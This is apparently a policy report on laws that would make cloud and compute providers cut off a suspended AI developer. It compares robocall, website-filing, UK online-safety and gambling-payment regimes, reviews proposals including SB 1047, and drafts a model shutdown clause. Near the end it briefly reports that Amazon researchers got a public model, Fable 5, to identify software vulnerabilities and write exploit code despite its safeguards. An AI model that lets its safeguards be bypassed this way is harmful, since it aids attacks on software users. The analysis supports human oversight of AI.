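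### Payment firms and unlawful gambling

In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which prohibits gambling businesses from knowingly accepting payments for unlawful online bets. The act also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules making payment firms block such payments. Firms had to comply from June 1, 2010. The rules cover card networks, wire transfers, checks, automated bank transfers and money transmitters, and require written procedures "reasonably designed" to identify and stop unlawful payments.

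The government decided against publishing a list of unlawful gambling businesses because a business may offer lawful bets in one state and unlawful ones in another, and can change its name. Payment firms therefore have to judge for themselves which gambling is unlawful. A bank asks new business customers about their activities, and if it sees more than a minimal risk of online gambling, it can require a certification or evidence of a gambling license. Card networks give each type of merchant a code, so the bank that issued a card can refuse payments with the gambling code.

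These checks depend on what the customer tells the bank. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker with disguising gambling payments as purchases of goods such as jewelry and golf balls from fake online shops. Prosecutors also said some poker companies had persuaded small, struggling banks to process their payments by offering to invest in them. They accused a part-owner of one such bank, in Utah, of agreeing to process payments in return for a $10 million investment.

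The Utah case is relevant to premise 4 because some compute providers also have money at stake in the developers they supply. A major cloud company has much more to lose from breaking the law than a failing local bank, but an order to cut off Marram would still require it to act against its own investment. A smaller operator that had borrowed heavily to build Marram's cluster might face a choice more like the Utah bank's.

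The 2006 act gives suppliers the clearest legal protection of the four regimes. A payment firm is not liable to anyone for blocking a payment that it reasonably believes is unlawful. Payment firms bear the cost of compliance. The act sets no special fine for those that fail to block payments, and it leaves enforcement to bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission.

This protection makes it safe for banks to block lawful payments too. New Jersey's licensed online casinos opened in November 2013, but many banks kept refusing payments to them. About a year later, the state's gambling regulator reported that only about 44 percent of attempted Visa deposits succeeded. Congress had told the agencies to ensure that their rules did not block lawful gambling, but a bank could earn little from these payments and avoided legal risk by refusing them all.

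The law did drive some large gambling companies out of the United States. PartyGaming, then a leading online poker company, stopped serving Americans when the act became law in October 2006. Payment firms didn't have to comply with the blocking rules until more than three years later, so fear of prosecution probably mattered more than blocked payments. PokerStars and Full Tilt stayed and gained many of the customers PartyGaming gave up. Offshore sites also accept cryptocurrency, which lets gamblers avoid some of the payment systems covered by the rules.

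The same act separately lets federal or state lawyers ask a court to order an internet company to remove or disable an illegal gambling site on a server it controls. The company must receive notice and a chance to respond. The order must identify where the site is and may not require the company to monitor its other customers. Congress has therefore already allowed courts to order a host to stop serving an unlawful business, though only for gambling.

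### The regimes side by side

| | US robocall database | Chinese website filing | UK Online Safety Act | US gambling payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The FCC removes a filing | A site has no filing, or the authority closes it | A court finds a continuing breach, or a likely one for an interim order | A payment appears to fund an unlawful bet |
| Suppliers with a duty | All phone carriers that receive calls directly | Hosting and internet access companies | Suppliers that the court names | Firms in five payment systems |
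| Deadline | Two business days | Before service begins; immediately after a closure | The date in the order | When the firm processes the payment |
| Penalty for the supplier | Up to $23,727 per call (2023 limit) | 10,000 yuan; risk to its own license | Contempt of court | Action by its regulator |
| Protection from lawsuits | The legal ban on accepting calls | The legal ban on service | The court order | Immunity for reasonable blocking |
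| Who pays | Carriers | Hosts | Unsettled | Payment firms |
| Results | Nearly 1,400 removals in August 2025; effect on illegal calls unknown | 41 percent fewer sites in 2010, with several causes | No known orders; some sites blocked British users | Some companies left; banks also refused lawful payments |
| Evasion | New names and suspected dummy filings | Foreign hosts and purchased filings | VPNs and copies of sites | False merchants and cryptocurrency |

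### Public lists and named suppliers

The FCC's database and China's filing system work as public lists. When the regulator changes an entry, the change automatically binds every supplier, including any that the barred firm approaches later. British court orders bind only the suppliers they name, so a service that loses its payment processor can look for another, and Ofcom may have to return to court to stop the new one.

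The main advantage of a list is that an AI regulator would not have to know about all of Marram's contracts. Seven firms stand between Marram and its hardware or customers, and the regulator might know of only three. If it sent orders to those three, the other four could keep serving Marram. If it put Marram on a list that every supplier had to check, the reseller would have to stop serving Marram even if the regulator had never heard of the reseller.

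For this to work, the reseller would need its own duty to refuse barred customers. A phone carrier checks only the company that hands it a call, even if the call began elsewhere. The system can still stop a barred company because the carrier it connects to directly must refuse its calls. If compute rules covered only large cloud operators, Marram could keep renting through its reseller.

Lists also differ in how they treat new companies. The phone and website systems list the companies that suppliers may serve, so a new company gets no service until it registers. Under sanctions lists, which name the companies that suppliers may not serve, a new company gets service unless someone connects it to a listed one. A list of permitted companies makes it harder for a barred firm to return under a new name, but only if the regulator checks new entries. The FCC's trouble with dummy filings shows what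 can happen when registration is cheap and easy.

A named order can be more precise than a list. A court could tell Marram's cloud operator to stop one training run, preserve the stored files and leave the chatbot online, and give a different instruction to the company that sells Marram's model through its hosted service. The FCC's database shows carriers only whether each company is listed, which would suit a full suspension but would be too blunt for a suspension that covers one model. An error in a list also affects every supplier at once. The FCC apparently removed some phone companies by mistake, and they would have felt the effects within two days.

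The gambling payment rules give suppliers neither a list to check nor an order to follow. Suppliers have to decide for themselves who is breaking the law, and they may refuse lawful customers to be safe, as the New Jersey banks did. An AI law that merely prohibited compute providers from supporting "unlicensed development" would create a similar problem. Providers would have to guess which customers' jobs needed a license, usually without being able to see what those jobs were.

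### Decisions by regulators and courts

The FCC's own staff can remove a company, while Ofcom has to persuade a judge. Even so, the FCC took almost 17 months from the first notice to remove the 1,203 companies, and Ofcom spent 15 months on the suicide forum without obtaining an order. Both regulators spent most of that time establishing breaches and giving companies chances to correct them. Letting a regulator act without a court saves little time if the regulator has to complete a long investigation first.

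The British system requires a continuing breach, which creates another delay. Marram could stop training the day before a hearing, argue that there was no continuing violation, and start again a week later. The FCC avoids this because a removal lasts until it lets the company file again, even if the company has stopped making illegal calls. A license suspension would work similarly, since Marram would need the regulator's permission to resume training.

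A court order helps the supplier by leaving less doubt about what the law requires. A judge's order that named Amazon and Google would have been much harder to question than Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Court review also protects a developer from a regulator acting out of political hostility, provided the judge hears from both sides before the developer is harmed.

Either a regulator or a court could add a company to a public list or issue an order naming particular suppliers. The legal deadline for suppliers can be short in either system. The British act lets the court choose the date, so a judge could require a supplier to withdraw within hours if the risk were serious enough.

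### Where compute differs

Orders addressed to individual suppliers are more practical for frontier AI training than for robocalls. The FCC almost has to use a public list because it could not send a separate order to thousands of carriers each time it removes a company. Far fewer companies can rent out 40,000 modern AI chips in one place. An AI regulator could plausibly contact all of them in an afternoon, so it would need a list mainly to cover resellers and smaller suppliers.

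Finding a new supplier is also much harder for a frontier developer. A small phone company can connect to another carrier quickly, and a website can often move to a new host within a day. Marram would have to find thousands of available chips with fast connections between them, then move its data and adapt its software. Switching suppliers might delay its training by months, though its chatbot would be easier to move.

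A mistaken cut-off could therefore harm Marram more than a mistaken block harms a website that can quickly return. It could also affect millions of people who use Marram's products. The FCC's exception for 911 calls is relevant because a hospital or power company might depend on a chatbot or other service that runs on the suspended developer's machines. An AI regulator could not identify these uses as easily as a carrier recognizes an emergency number.

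The carriers' compliance is also limited evidence of how cloud operators would behave. It shows that suppliers can act on a public list within two days, but not that they would act as quickly against a customer that provides most of their revenue. Most of the companies the FCC removed were probably small customers, whose calls a carrier could refuse without losing much revenue. A cloud operator that dropped Marram might leave an entire building idle.

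Phone companies need other companies' networks to reach the people their customers call, and a gambling site that takes dollars needs the payment system. Neither can replace that access by buying more equipment. But an AI developer that owns enough chips can train a model in its own building without connecting to another company's computers.

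## Proposed shutdown duties for AI compute providers

No US law requires a compute provider to cut off an AI developer that has lost a license. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and companies have proposed duties for providers. These are often called know-your-customer rules and, like the banking rules they are modeled on, require providers to verify who their customers are and keep records. Most of these duties would not stop Marram, because its cloud operator could verify Marram's identity, report its training run on time and keep renting it 40,000 chips.

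### Five separate duties

The proposals combine five duties, and a law could impose any one of them without the others:

1. Identify customers: find out who is renting the chips and who ultimately controls that company.
2. Report large training runs: tell the government when a customer uses enough compute to train a frontier model.
3. Refuse unlicensed customers: check that a developer has a valid license and stop supplying it if the license lapses.
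4. Keep a working shutdown capability: be able to stop a customer's machines quickly, even if nobody ever orders it.
5. Obey a named suspension order: stop supplying a particular developer when the regulator says so.

The fifth duty is the provider-side order itself. The third, checking the developer's license, can have the same effect if providers must keep checking, as phone carriers do with the FCC's database. Identification helps a provider find accounts that a developer holds under other names, and a shutdown capability lets the provider obey an order faster. Reports are most useful before a suspension, when the regulator may not know that a training run exists.

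### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

In May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a plan for US legislation. It proposed licensing the developers of the most capable models and, separately, the data centers that run them. To get a license, a data center operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety. The operator would also identify the customers using a model in some sensitive cases. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, would have to run in licensed data centers able to apply "safety brakes" if the systems' own controls failed.

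Microsoft designed those brakes to shut down a system that malfunctions, not to stop a developer that breaks the law. The plan did not require providers to obey a suspension order. It would still have given a regulator some power over them, because a provider that ignored the regulator's wishes would have risked its own license.

Egan and Heim proposed something closer to a suspension power later that year. Under their scheme, a provider would identify a large customer's directors and anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control. The provider would set internal warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a compute threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. The provider would report only customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or links to a country of concern. Marram, an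 American company with well-known investors, might therefore never be reported.

The government could also direct a provider "to pause or cease providing compute" to anyone who violated the scheme. This is a limited form of the fifth duty, because the violation would be something like hiding an owner rather than training a dangerous model. Egan and Heim add that if Congress made the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, providers could check that customers met them before granting access. That would move the scheme toward the third duty.

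Egan and Heim's account of banking suggests that such duties achieve little without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Bank customers also learned to split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several providers, and antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other about a shared customer. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on what providers can share and, if necessary, legal protection for sharing it.

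The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule on January 29, 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Commerce could also have ordered providers to close or restrict the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of customers in particular countries, over malicious cyber activity. The proposal included the first two duties and something like the fifth, but none applied to American customers.

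The proposal depended on two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on AI training. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for those reports. The 2021 order remained in force, but Commerce did not turn the proposal into a final rule, and in December 2026 Microsoft was still asking for a mandate of this kind.

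While the rule was open for comment, Heim and colleagues recommended extending it to domestic customers who use frontier-scale compute. They also wanted providers to withhold compute from a large training run until the developer had the necessary approvals, and to help enforce rulings such as the denial of a license. Their proposal covers the third and fifth duties in principle but does not set deadlines, penalties or procedures for an order.

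### SB 1047 and its duty on cluster operators

California came closest to enacting a shutdown duty. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, passed both houses in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

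Most of the bill applied to developers of "covered models", chiefly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Section 22604 applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", defined as a set of machines that could train AI, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

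The operator needed written policies and procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. It had to collect the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It had to repeat these checks each time the customer returned for a similar amount of compute. It also had to record the IP addresses the customer logged in from, keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request.

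Finally, the operator had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of all the machines on which a customer was training or running models that the customer controlled.

The bill included the fourth duty but not the fifth. An operator had to be able to stop Marram, but the bill gave no agency the power to order it to. The attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, which would have left the decision to a judge. The bill created no license, so operators had no duty to refuse unlicensed customers. They also did not have to report training runs on their own initiative.

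The wording left other gaps. "Promptly" could mean an hour or a week. A hosted model service might have fallen outside the duty, because its customers use a model that the cloud company controls. The bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they shut down their own models, but the section on cluster operators had no such requirement.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzed an earlier draft of the bill in June. That draft limited the operator's shutdown capability to resources used to train a covered model and did not include the word "promptly." However, it expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The legislature removed that provision before passing the bill, though judges would still have had general power to grant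 injunctions.

The bill's threshold for a cluster was surprisingly high. Marram's 40,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, so their combined theoretical capacity is 4 × 10¹⁹, less than half the threshold. If the chips run twice as fast on less precise numbers, the cluster reaches 8 × 10¹⁹, which is still too small. Yet it can perform 10²⁶ operations in about 72 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $138 million, enough for Marram's model to be a covered model. The bill would therefore have imposed duties on Marram as a developer but none on its cloud operator.

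Newer chips would have brought more clusters under the law. About 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips together reach 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and fewer than 3,000 Rubin chips reach that speed on 4-bit numbers. The bill did not specify how precise the calculations had to be, so operators and the state could have disagreed about whether a cluster qualified.

The penalties were small compared with the rent an operator could collect. An operator faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. At $2 per chip per hour, Marram pays its operator $1.92 million a day. The operator would earn back a $50,000 fine in 38 minutes and the $10 million maximum in just over five days.

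### What SB 53 kept

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the text in a public database of AI laws, contains no duties for compute providers. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law does not require anyone to identify cloud customers, refuse them service or keep a shutdown capability, which had earlier been proposed as a duty for developers.

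SB 53 kept other parts of SB 1047, including incident reporting by developers, protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and innovation. A cloud company has duties under SB 53 as a developer if it trains its own frontier models, but it has none for renting chips to Marram.

### Proposals in late 2026

Microsoft returned to the subject on December 8, 2026, with *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). It recommends that providers identify who is obtaining frontier-scale compute and who ultimately controls that access, and that they look for signs that a customer is evading the rules or seriously misusing AI. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) adds that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wants the government to require providers to report questionable behavior.

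The white paper also recommends that legislators authorize in advance a series of increasingly strict enforcement measures, starting with extra testing and ending, if necessary, with restrictions on access to computing power. This authority could support orders to cloud companies, but the paper's executive summary does not specify whether the government would issue such orders or limit the computing power developers may use. For high-consequence AI systems, Microsoft again recommends an external safety brake that can pause or terminate unauthorized activity.

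Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*, reports that Smith wants Congress to pass legislation in the first half of 2027 that would let the government halt the release of a frontier model it considered too dangerous. Smith also suggested that lawmakers consider limiting how much compute private companies use at the absolute frontier. Such a limit would apply to everyone, whereas a suspension applies to one developer.

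Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a different law in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. None of these provisions obliges compute providers to act, so if a developer ignored an order to stop training, the government would have to rely on other law to reach the developer's compute suppliers.

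An Anthropic draft bill that Politico published in October would let the government block a model if it could show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. That power applies to models and places no duty on compute providers. But if the court issued an injunction, the ordinary rules for injunctions might bind suppliers that knowingly helped the developer disobey it.

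The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Those measures would make some training illegal for everyone, but banning the development of a system is different from requiring cloud companies to stop supplying its developer. To enforce the ban through those companies, Congress would need to specify when renting out chips counts as taking part in banned development and how quickly a provider must stop.

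The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring most data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt under cybersecurity regulation. A minister could then give a regulated company directions if a threat to its networks or computer systems endangered national security. This power might cover an AI system that was attacking its host's network, but probably not a paying tenant whose AI license had been suspended. Britain does not license frontier developers in any case.

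The table places the main proposals that deal with compute providers, along with SB 53, by duty.

| Proposal | Identify customers | Report large training runs | Refuse unlicensed customers | Keep a shutdown capability | Obey a named order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2023 plan | In sensitive cases | No | No | For AI that controls critical infrastructure | No |
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Yes | High-risk customers only | If safety rules become mandatory | Not separately | Against violators of the scheme |
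| Commerce Department rule, proposed January 2024 | Foreign customers | Foreign customers | No | No | Against certain foreign customers |
| Heim and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Providers already have it | In principle |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | Records on request | No | Yes | No |
| SB 53, enacted 2025 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Microsoft, December 2026 | Yes | Suspicious behavior | Not specified | For high-consequence systems | Possible later limits on compute |

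### A minimal clause

A fairly short provision in a licensing law could fill the last column. The draft below assumes that Congress has given a regulator the power to suspend a developer's license after a written finding, with a prompt hearing for the developer. The July FRONTIER Act would do the same for orders against models.

1. Trigger. When the regulator suspends a developer's license, it may order compute providers to stop supplying the suspended activities. The order must be in writing, cite the suspension and expire no later than the suspension does.
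2. Recipients. The order binds every provider it names. Any other provider must stop supplying the developer once it knows that the developer is on the regulator's public list of suspended companies. "Provider" includes resellers and hosted model services. Before supplying a customer with more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, a provider must identify the customer and its owners and check the list.
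3. Deadline. A named provider must refuse new requests at once and stop the suspended activities within 24 hours. Other providers have two business days from the listing. The regulator may allow more time to protect life or critical infrastructure. Providers that supply any customer above the threshold must test their shutdown procedure every year.
4. Scope. The order must state whether it covers training, internal use, sale or all three, and which models. A provider that cannot stop only those activities must tell the regulator within six hours. The regulator must then decide whether to change the order or limit the developer's total compute.
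5. Data preservation. From the moment it receives the order, the provider must block changes to the developer's stored files and downloads of them. It must keep the files and allow any access that the regulator approves.
6. Proof of compliance. Within 24 hours of the stop, a senior officer must certify what the provider stopped and when. The provider must report the developer's daily compute use until the order ends, and the regulator may inspect its records. The provider may use information it collects under this clause only to comply with it.
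7. Immunity. Nobody may sue a provider for what it does in good faith to obey the order, even if a court later cancels the order. This protection does not cover anything the order did not require.
8. Cost. Providers pay for their own preparations. The regulator pays the reasonable expenses of carrying out an order, but not lost rent.
9. Penalty. A provider that knowingly disobeys owes $1 million or twice the developer's daily rent, whichever is greater, for each day of disobedience. It also owes any financial benefit it gained. Willful disobedience is a crime.
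10. Restoration. When the order ends, the regulator must notify the named providers and correct its list on the same day. Providers must restore access to files within 24 hours and computing capacity as their contracts require. A provider may not use the order as a reason to end the contract.

The clause contains every duty except reporting large training runs. A regulator does not need those reports to enforce a suspension it has already imposed.

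### Orders, deadlines and scope

The formal requirements in the first item are a response to Hegseth's attempt to isolate Anthropic with a social media post. Amazon and Google waited for the official letter and kept supplying Anthropic. An order that cites a specific law and suspension would leave a provider's lawyers much less to dispute. The expiry date matters because a provisional suspension might last only 45 days, and a provider should know whether it is still bound after that.

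The clause combines orders to named providers with a public list. The orders give Marram's main cloud operator the exact instructions it needs, and the list extends the duty, without individual notice, to resellers unknown to the regulator.

The threshold for identity checks comes from the November export rule, so some companies with data centers abroad already have to calculate it for customers from China. It equals 334 B200 chips, while SB 1047's threshold would have required about 67 times as many. The 334-chip threshold easily covers Marram, along with many customers that could never train a frontier model. Those customers would give their names and owners once, and the provider would check them against a list that might contain one or two companies.

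A deadline of 24 hours is short but plausible. In June AWS announced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models about four hours after the government's letter, but it had Anthropic's help and did not have to search for accounts held by subsidiaries and contractors. If Marram kept training for the full 24 hours, it would perform only about 1.4 percent of the operations needed to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It could copy its weights in much less than 24 hours, so the block on downloads begins at once.

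Annual tests would help show whether an operator can carry out a shutdown. SB 1047 required operators to be able to shut down a customer's computing resources, but an operator could have written a procedure and never tried it. Stopping all of Marram's machines for a test would cost $80,000 an hour in rent and interrupt its training run. The operator could instead test the procedure on a small group of machines between jobs, and separately check that its staff can find every account linked to Marram.

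Under the fourth item, the provider does not have to choose between cutting off too much and too little. If the order covered only training and Marram also ran its chatbot on the same chips, the operator would tell the regulator that it could not separate the two uses. The regulator might then ration Marram's chips, or decide that the danger justified taking the chatbot down as well. The regulator should make this decision, rather than a cloud company's operations staff, because it is a judgment about public safety.

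### Immunity and cost

Without immunity, the operator would face a penalty if it disobeyed the order, or a lawsuit from Marram if it obeyed and a court later found the order invalid. Marram's three-year contract is worth about $2.1 billion at the assumed rent, and Marram could also claim for lost sales and a delayed model. The operator might therefore ask a court to confirm the order before acting on it, which would delay the shutdown by days or weeks.

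Under the draft clause, the provider is immune from liability for carrying out a mistaken order, so the developer bears the loss. Congress could let developers claim compensation from the government if a court found that the regulator had no reasonable basis for a suspension. The statute would have to say so explicitly, because people can sue the US government for damages only where Congress has agreed. Compensation would be fair to Marram, but it might also make the regulator hesitate in a real emergency.

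The immunity is deliberately narrow. If an official telephoned Marram's operator and hinted that it should drop Marram, the operator would not be protected if it complied, because there was no written order. An operator would also lose protection if it deleted Marram's files when the order required it to preserve them. Providers would therefore have a financial reason to insist on proper procedure, which gives developers some defense against informal pressure.

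Compliance should cost much less than in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, but banks must monitor vast numbers of customers and payments, while frontier-scale compute has few providers and customers. Egan and Heim add that orders this large usually go through a sales team, which may already investigate whether the customer can pay.

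Lost rent is a bigger problem. A 45-day suspension of Marram would put $86.4 million of its operator's revenue at risk. If the regulator had to replace that money, it might avoid suspending the largest developers, whose models could be the most dangerous. The draft therefore leaves operators and developers to settle lost rent in their contracts. An operator could require Marram to keep paying during a suspension, or ask for a deposit in advance. Developers with poor safety records might then pay more for compute, which would give them a useful incentive to improve. But a deposit would be harder on a small developer than on a rich one with the same record.

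The operator could reduce its losses by renting the idle chips to someone else for a few weeks, but it could not commit them for years, because its contract with Marram would remain in force and it would owe Marram the capacity again when the order ended.

### Providers that invest in developers or compete with them

Major cloud companies usually have their own interests in the AI market. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, and it also trains its own models. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, owns part of the company and competes with it through Gemini. Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that such ties had drawn scrutiny from competition authorities in the United States and Britain. They expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition because the rules would apply only to the largest providers and customers.

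A provider that has invested in a developer may be tempted to protect it. Suppose Marram is worth $100 billion and its cloud operator owns 10 percent. If stopping the training run would reduce Marram's value by 5 percent, the operator would lose $500 million on its shares, nearly six times the rent it would lose in a 45-day suspension. A penalty of twice that rent would be about $173 million, so the operator might lose less by disobeying. The draft clause therefore adds any financial benefit to the penalty and makes willful disobedience a crime, so the senior officer who has to sign the certificate would risk prosecution to protect the company's shares.

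The executive might still find less obvious ways to help, such as reading the order narrowly or taking the full 24 hours. An order that lists accounts and models makes this harder, and daily usage figures would show if Marram's compute had not fallen as expected. If the regulator doubted the figures, it could send inspectors.

A provider that competes with the developer may instead be tempted to shut down more than the order requires, delay restoration or give the idle chips to its own model team. Customer checks could also reveal a rival's plans. SB 1047, for example, would have required operators to ask about the business purpose of large rentals. The draft clause gives the provider no say in whether to suspend anyone, denies it immunity for excessive shutdowns, and bars it from passing compliance information to staff who build its own models.

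The clause would not prevent a cloud company from treating a rival badly in ordinary business. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and barred them from anticompetitive discrimination, but the legislature dropped that duty too. A licensing regulator could leave such problems to competition law.

Some also suspect that cloud companies support safety rules for their own advantage. *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress* (Endicott, 2026) argues that Microsoft appears to be making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. Microsoft's proposals are mixed evidence for this. According to Constantin, the company would exempt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from government testing to spare smaller developers. That exemption may also help Microsoft's cloud business, because people who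 download such models often need to rent chips to run them. But Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the compute for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of at companies like his own.

Microsoft's motives are a reason for Congress to write the thresholds and exemptions itself, though they do not determine whether the company's ideas are good. A small cloud company might struggle to pay for a compliance department, but checking a short public list and testing a shutdown procedure once a year would cost it relatively little.

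### Providers as police of their customers

Another objection, and a serious one for some of the proposals, is that these duties turn private companies into police. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could write AI safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for the government. Microsoft proposes that providers watch for signs of serious misuse. A provider doing either has to judge whether its customers are behaving badly, usually without seeing their code or data. A company testing its own software for security flaws could look much like an attacker. To be safe, the provider may report or reject lawful customers, as banks did with licensed gambling in New Jersey.

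Closer monitoring could also drive customers away from American providers. Egan and Heim warned that requirements that significantly affect privacy would provoke an industry backlash, and that customers who value privacy might move to countries with looser rules.

The draft clause avoids most of this because the provider does not have to decide whether anyone has broken the law. It identifies its largest customers, checks their names against a list and carries out written orders. It does not inspect their work or look for suspicious behavior. Heim and colleagues recommend keeping verification separate from enforcement, since a government may have grounds for a cut-off that the provider does not know about.

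Because of this restraint, the regulator gets less help in finding violations. If Marram rented chips through a company with no visible connection to it, the provider would have no duty to notice that the new customer's training run resembled the one it had just stopped. Congress could add a duty to report any customer whose total use passed 10²⁶ operations. Providers could calculate that total from billing records without judging whether a customer was suspicious, but they would file many reports about developers that had done nothing unusual. Egan and Heim note that a project's total compute can be two to four times what the actual training run uses, because developers also run experiments. Marram's total could therefore reach 10²⁶ when its largest run had used only a quarter of that.

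A hostile government could misuse even a narrow shutdown power. In February 2026, cloud companies could ignore Hegseth's ban partly because no law backed it. If providers had a tested procedure and legal immunity, and faced heavy penalties for refusing, officials who wanted to punish a developer could cut off its computing power within a day. Anthropic needed 17 days to win its first injunction, and a developer in Marram's position would be without its main cluster for a similar period. The written finding, the prompt hearing and the expiry date would limit the damage, but only if judges could hear the case within days and were willing to overrule the regulator on a question of public safety.

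## Speed, reliability and side effects compared with orders to the developer

The draft clause gives a named provider 24 hours to stop a suspended developer's work. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within five hours of receiving a government letter, and the government had not ordered any provider to act. That is a strong result for orders to the developer, but Anthropic chose to obey. A fair comparison has to include developers that stall or refuse, and the delays before anyone switches off a machine.

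### Five stages between a danger and a stop

The time to effect is the time from the first warning of a danger until the suspended activity has stopped and the regulator knows it. It has five stages:

1. Decision: the regulator establishes the facts and signs an order.
2. Delivery: the order reaches someone with the authority to carry it out. If the regulator doesn't know who supplies the developer, this includes finding out.
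3. Identification of accounts: the recipient works out which machines, accounts or services the order covers.
4. Execution: the recipient stops them.
5. Confirmation: the regulator checks that they have stopped.

The decision takes about as long on either route. A developer-side order then has one recipient, which already knows where its models run. A provider-side order may have several, and although they can work at the same time, the suspension is complete only when the last of them has finished:

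Time until everything stops = decision + the longest (delivery + identification + execution) of any provider

The suspension is complete only when the slowest provider finishes. The regulator may still care which provider finishes first, since one could stop a dangerous training run hours before another takes an ordinary chatbot offline.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small group of partners access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

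Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on Thursday during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

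Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government saw exporting Fable as a national security threat. Anthropic's side told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and allowed 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and worked on other companies' models. The deadline passed with both models still online.

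Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., with a warning of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The directive took effect immediately and covered every foreign national in any country. Because Anthropic could not identify those users, Americans lost access too.

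Copies of the companies' status notices record that night fairly exactly. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice, and Pingoru preserves AWS's. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) covers Netlify, a web hosting company whose gateway passes customers' requests to AI models.

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
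| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the directive | – |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces that it has suspended access | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access, according to press reports | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 4:25 a.m., June 13 | Netlify reports that requests to Fable are failing | 11 hours 4 minutes |

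The notices record when each company told its customers, which may differ from when the model became unavailable. Netlify's gateway had probably been failing for hours before the company posted a notice. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable in its Copilot coding assistant on June 12 and kept its other Claude models available. The government had not written to GitHub or Netlify and did not need to know that they offered Fable.

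The decision came about a day after Jassy's call, and delivery took almost no time. Identification and execution together took less than five hours. Confirming that the public service was suspended was easy because anyone could try to use it, but outsiders could not see whether Anthropic's foreign employees had stopped using the models internally.

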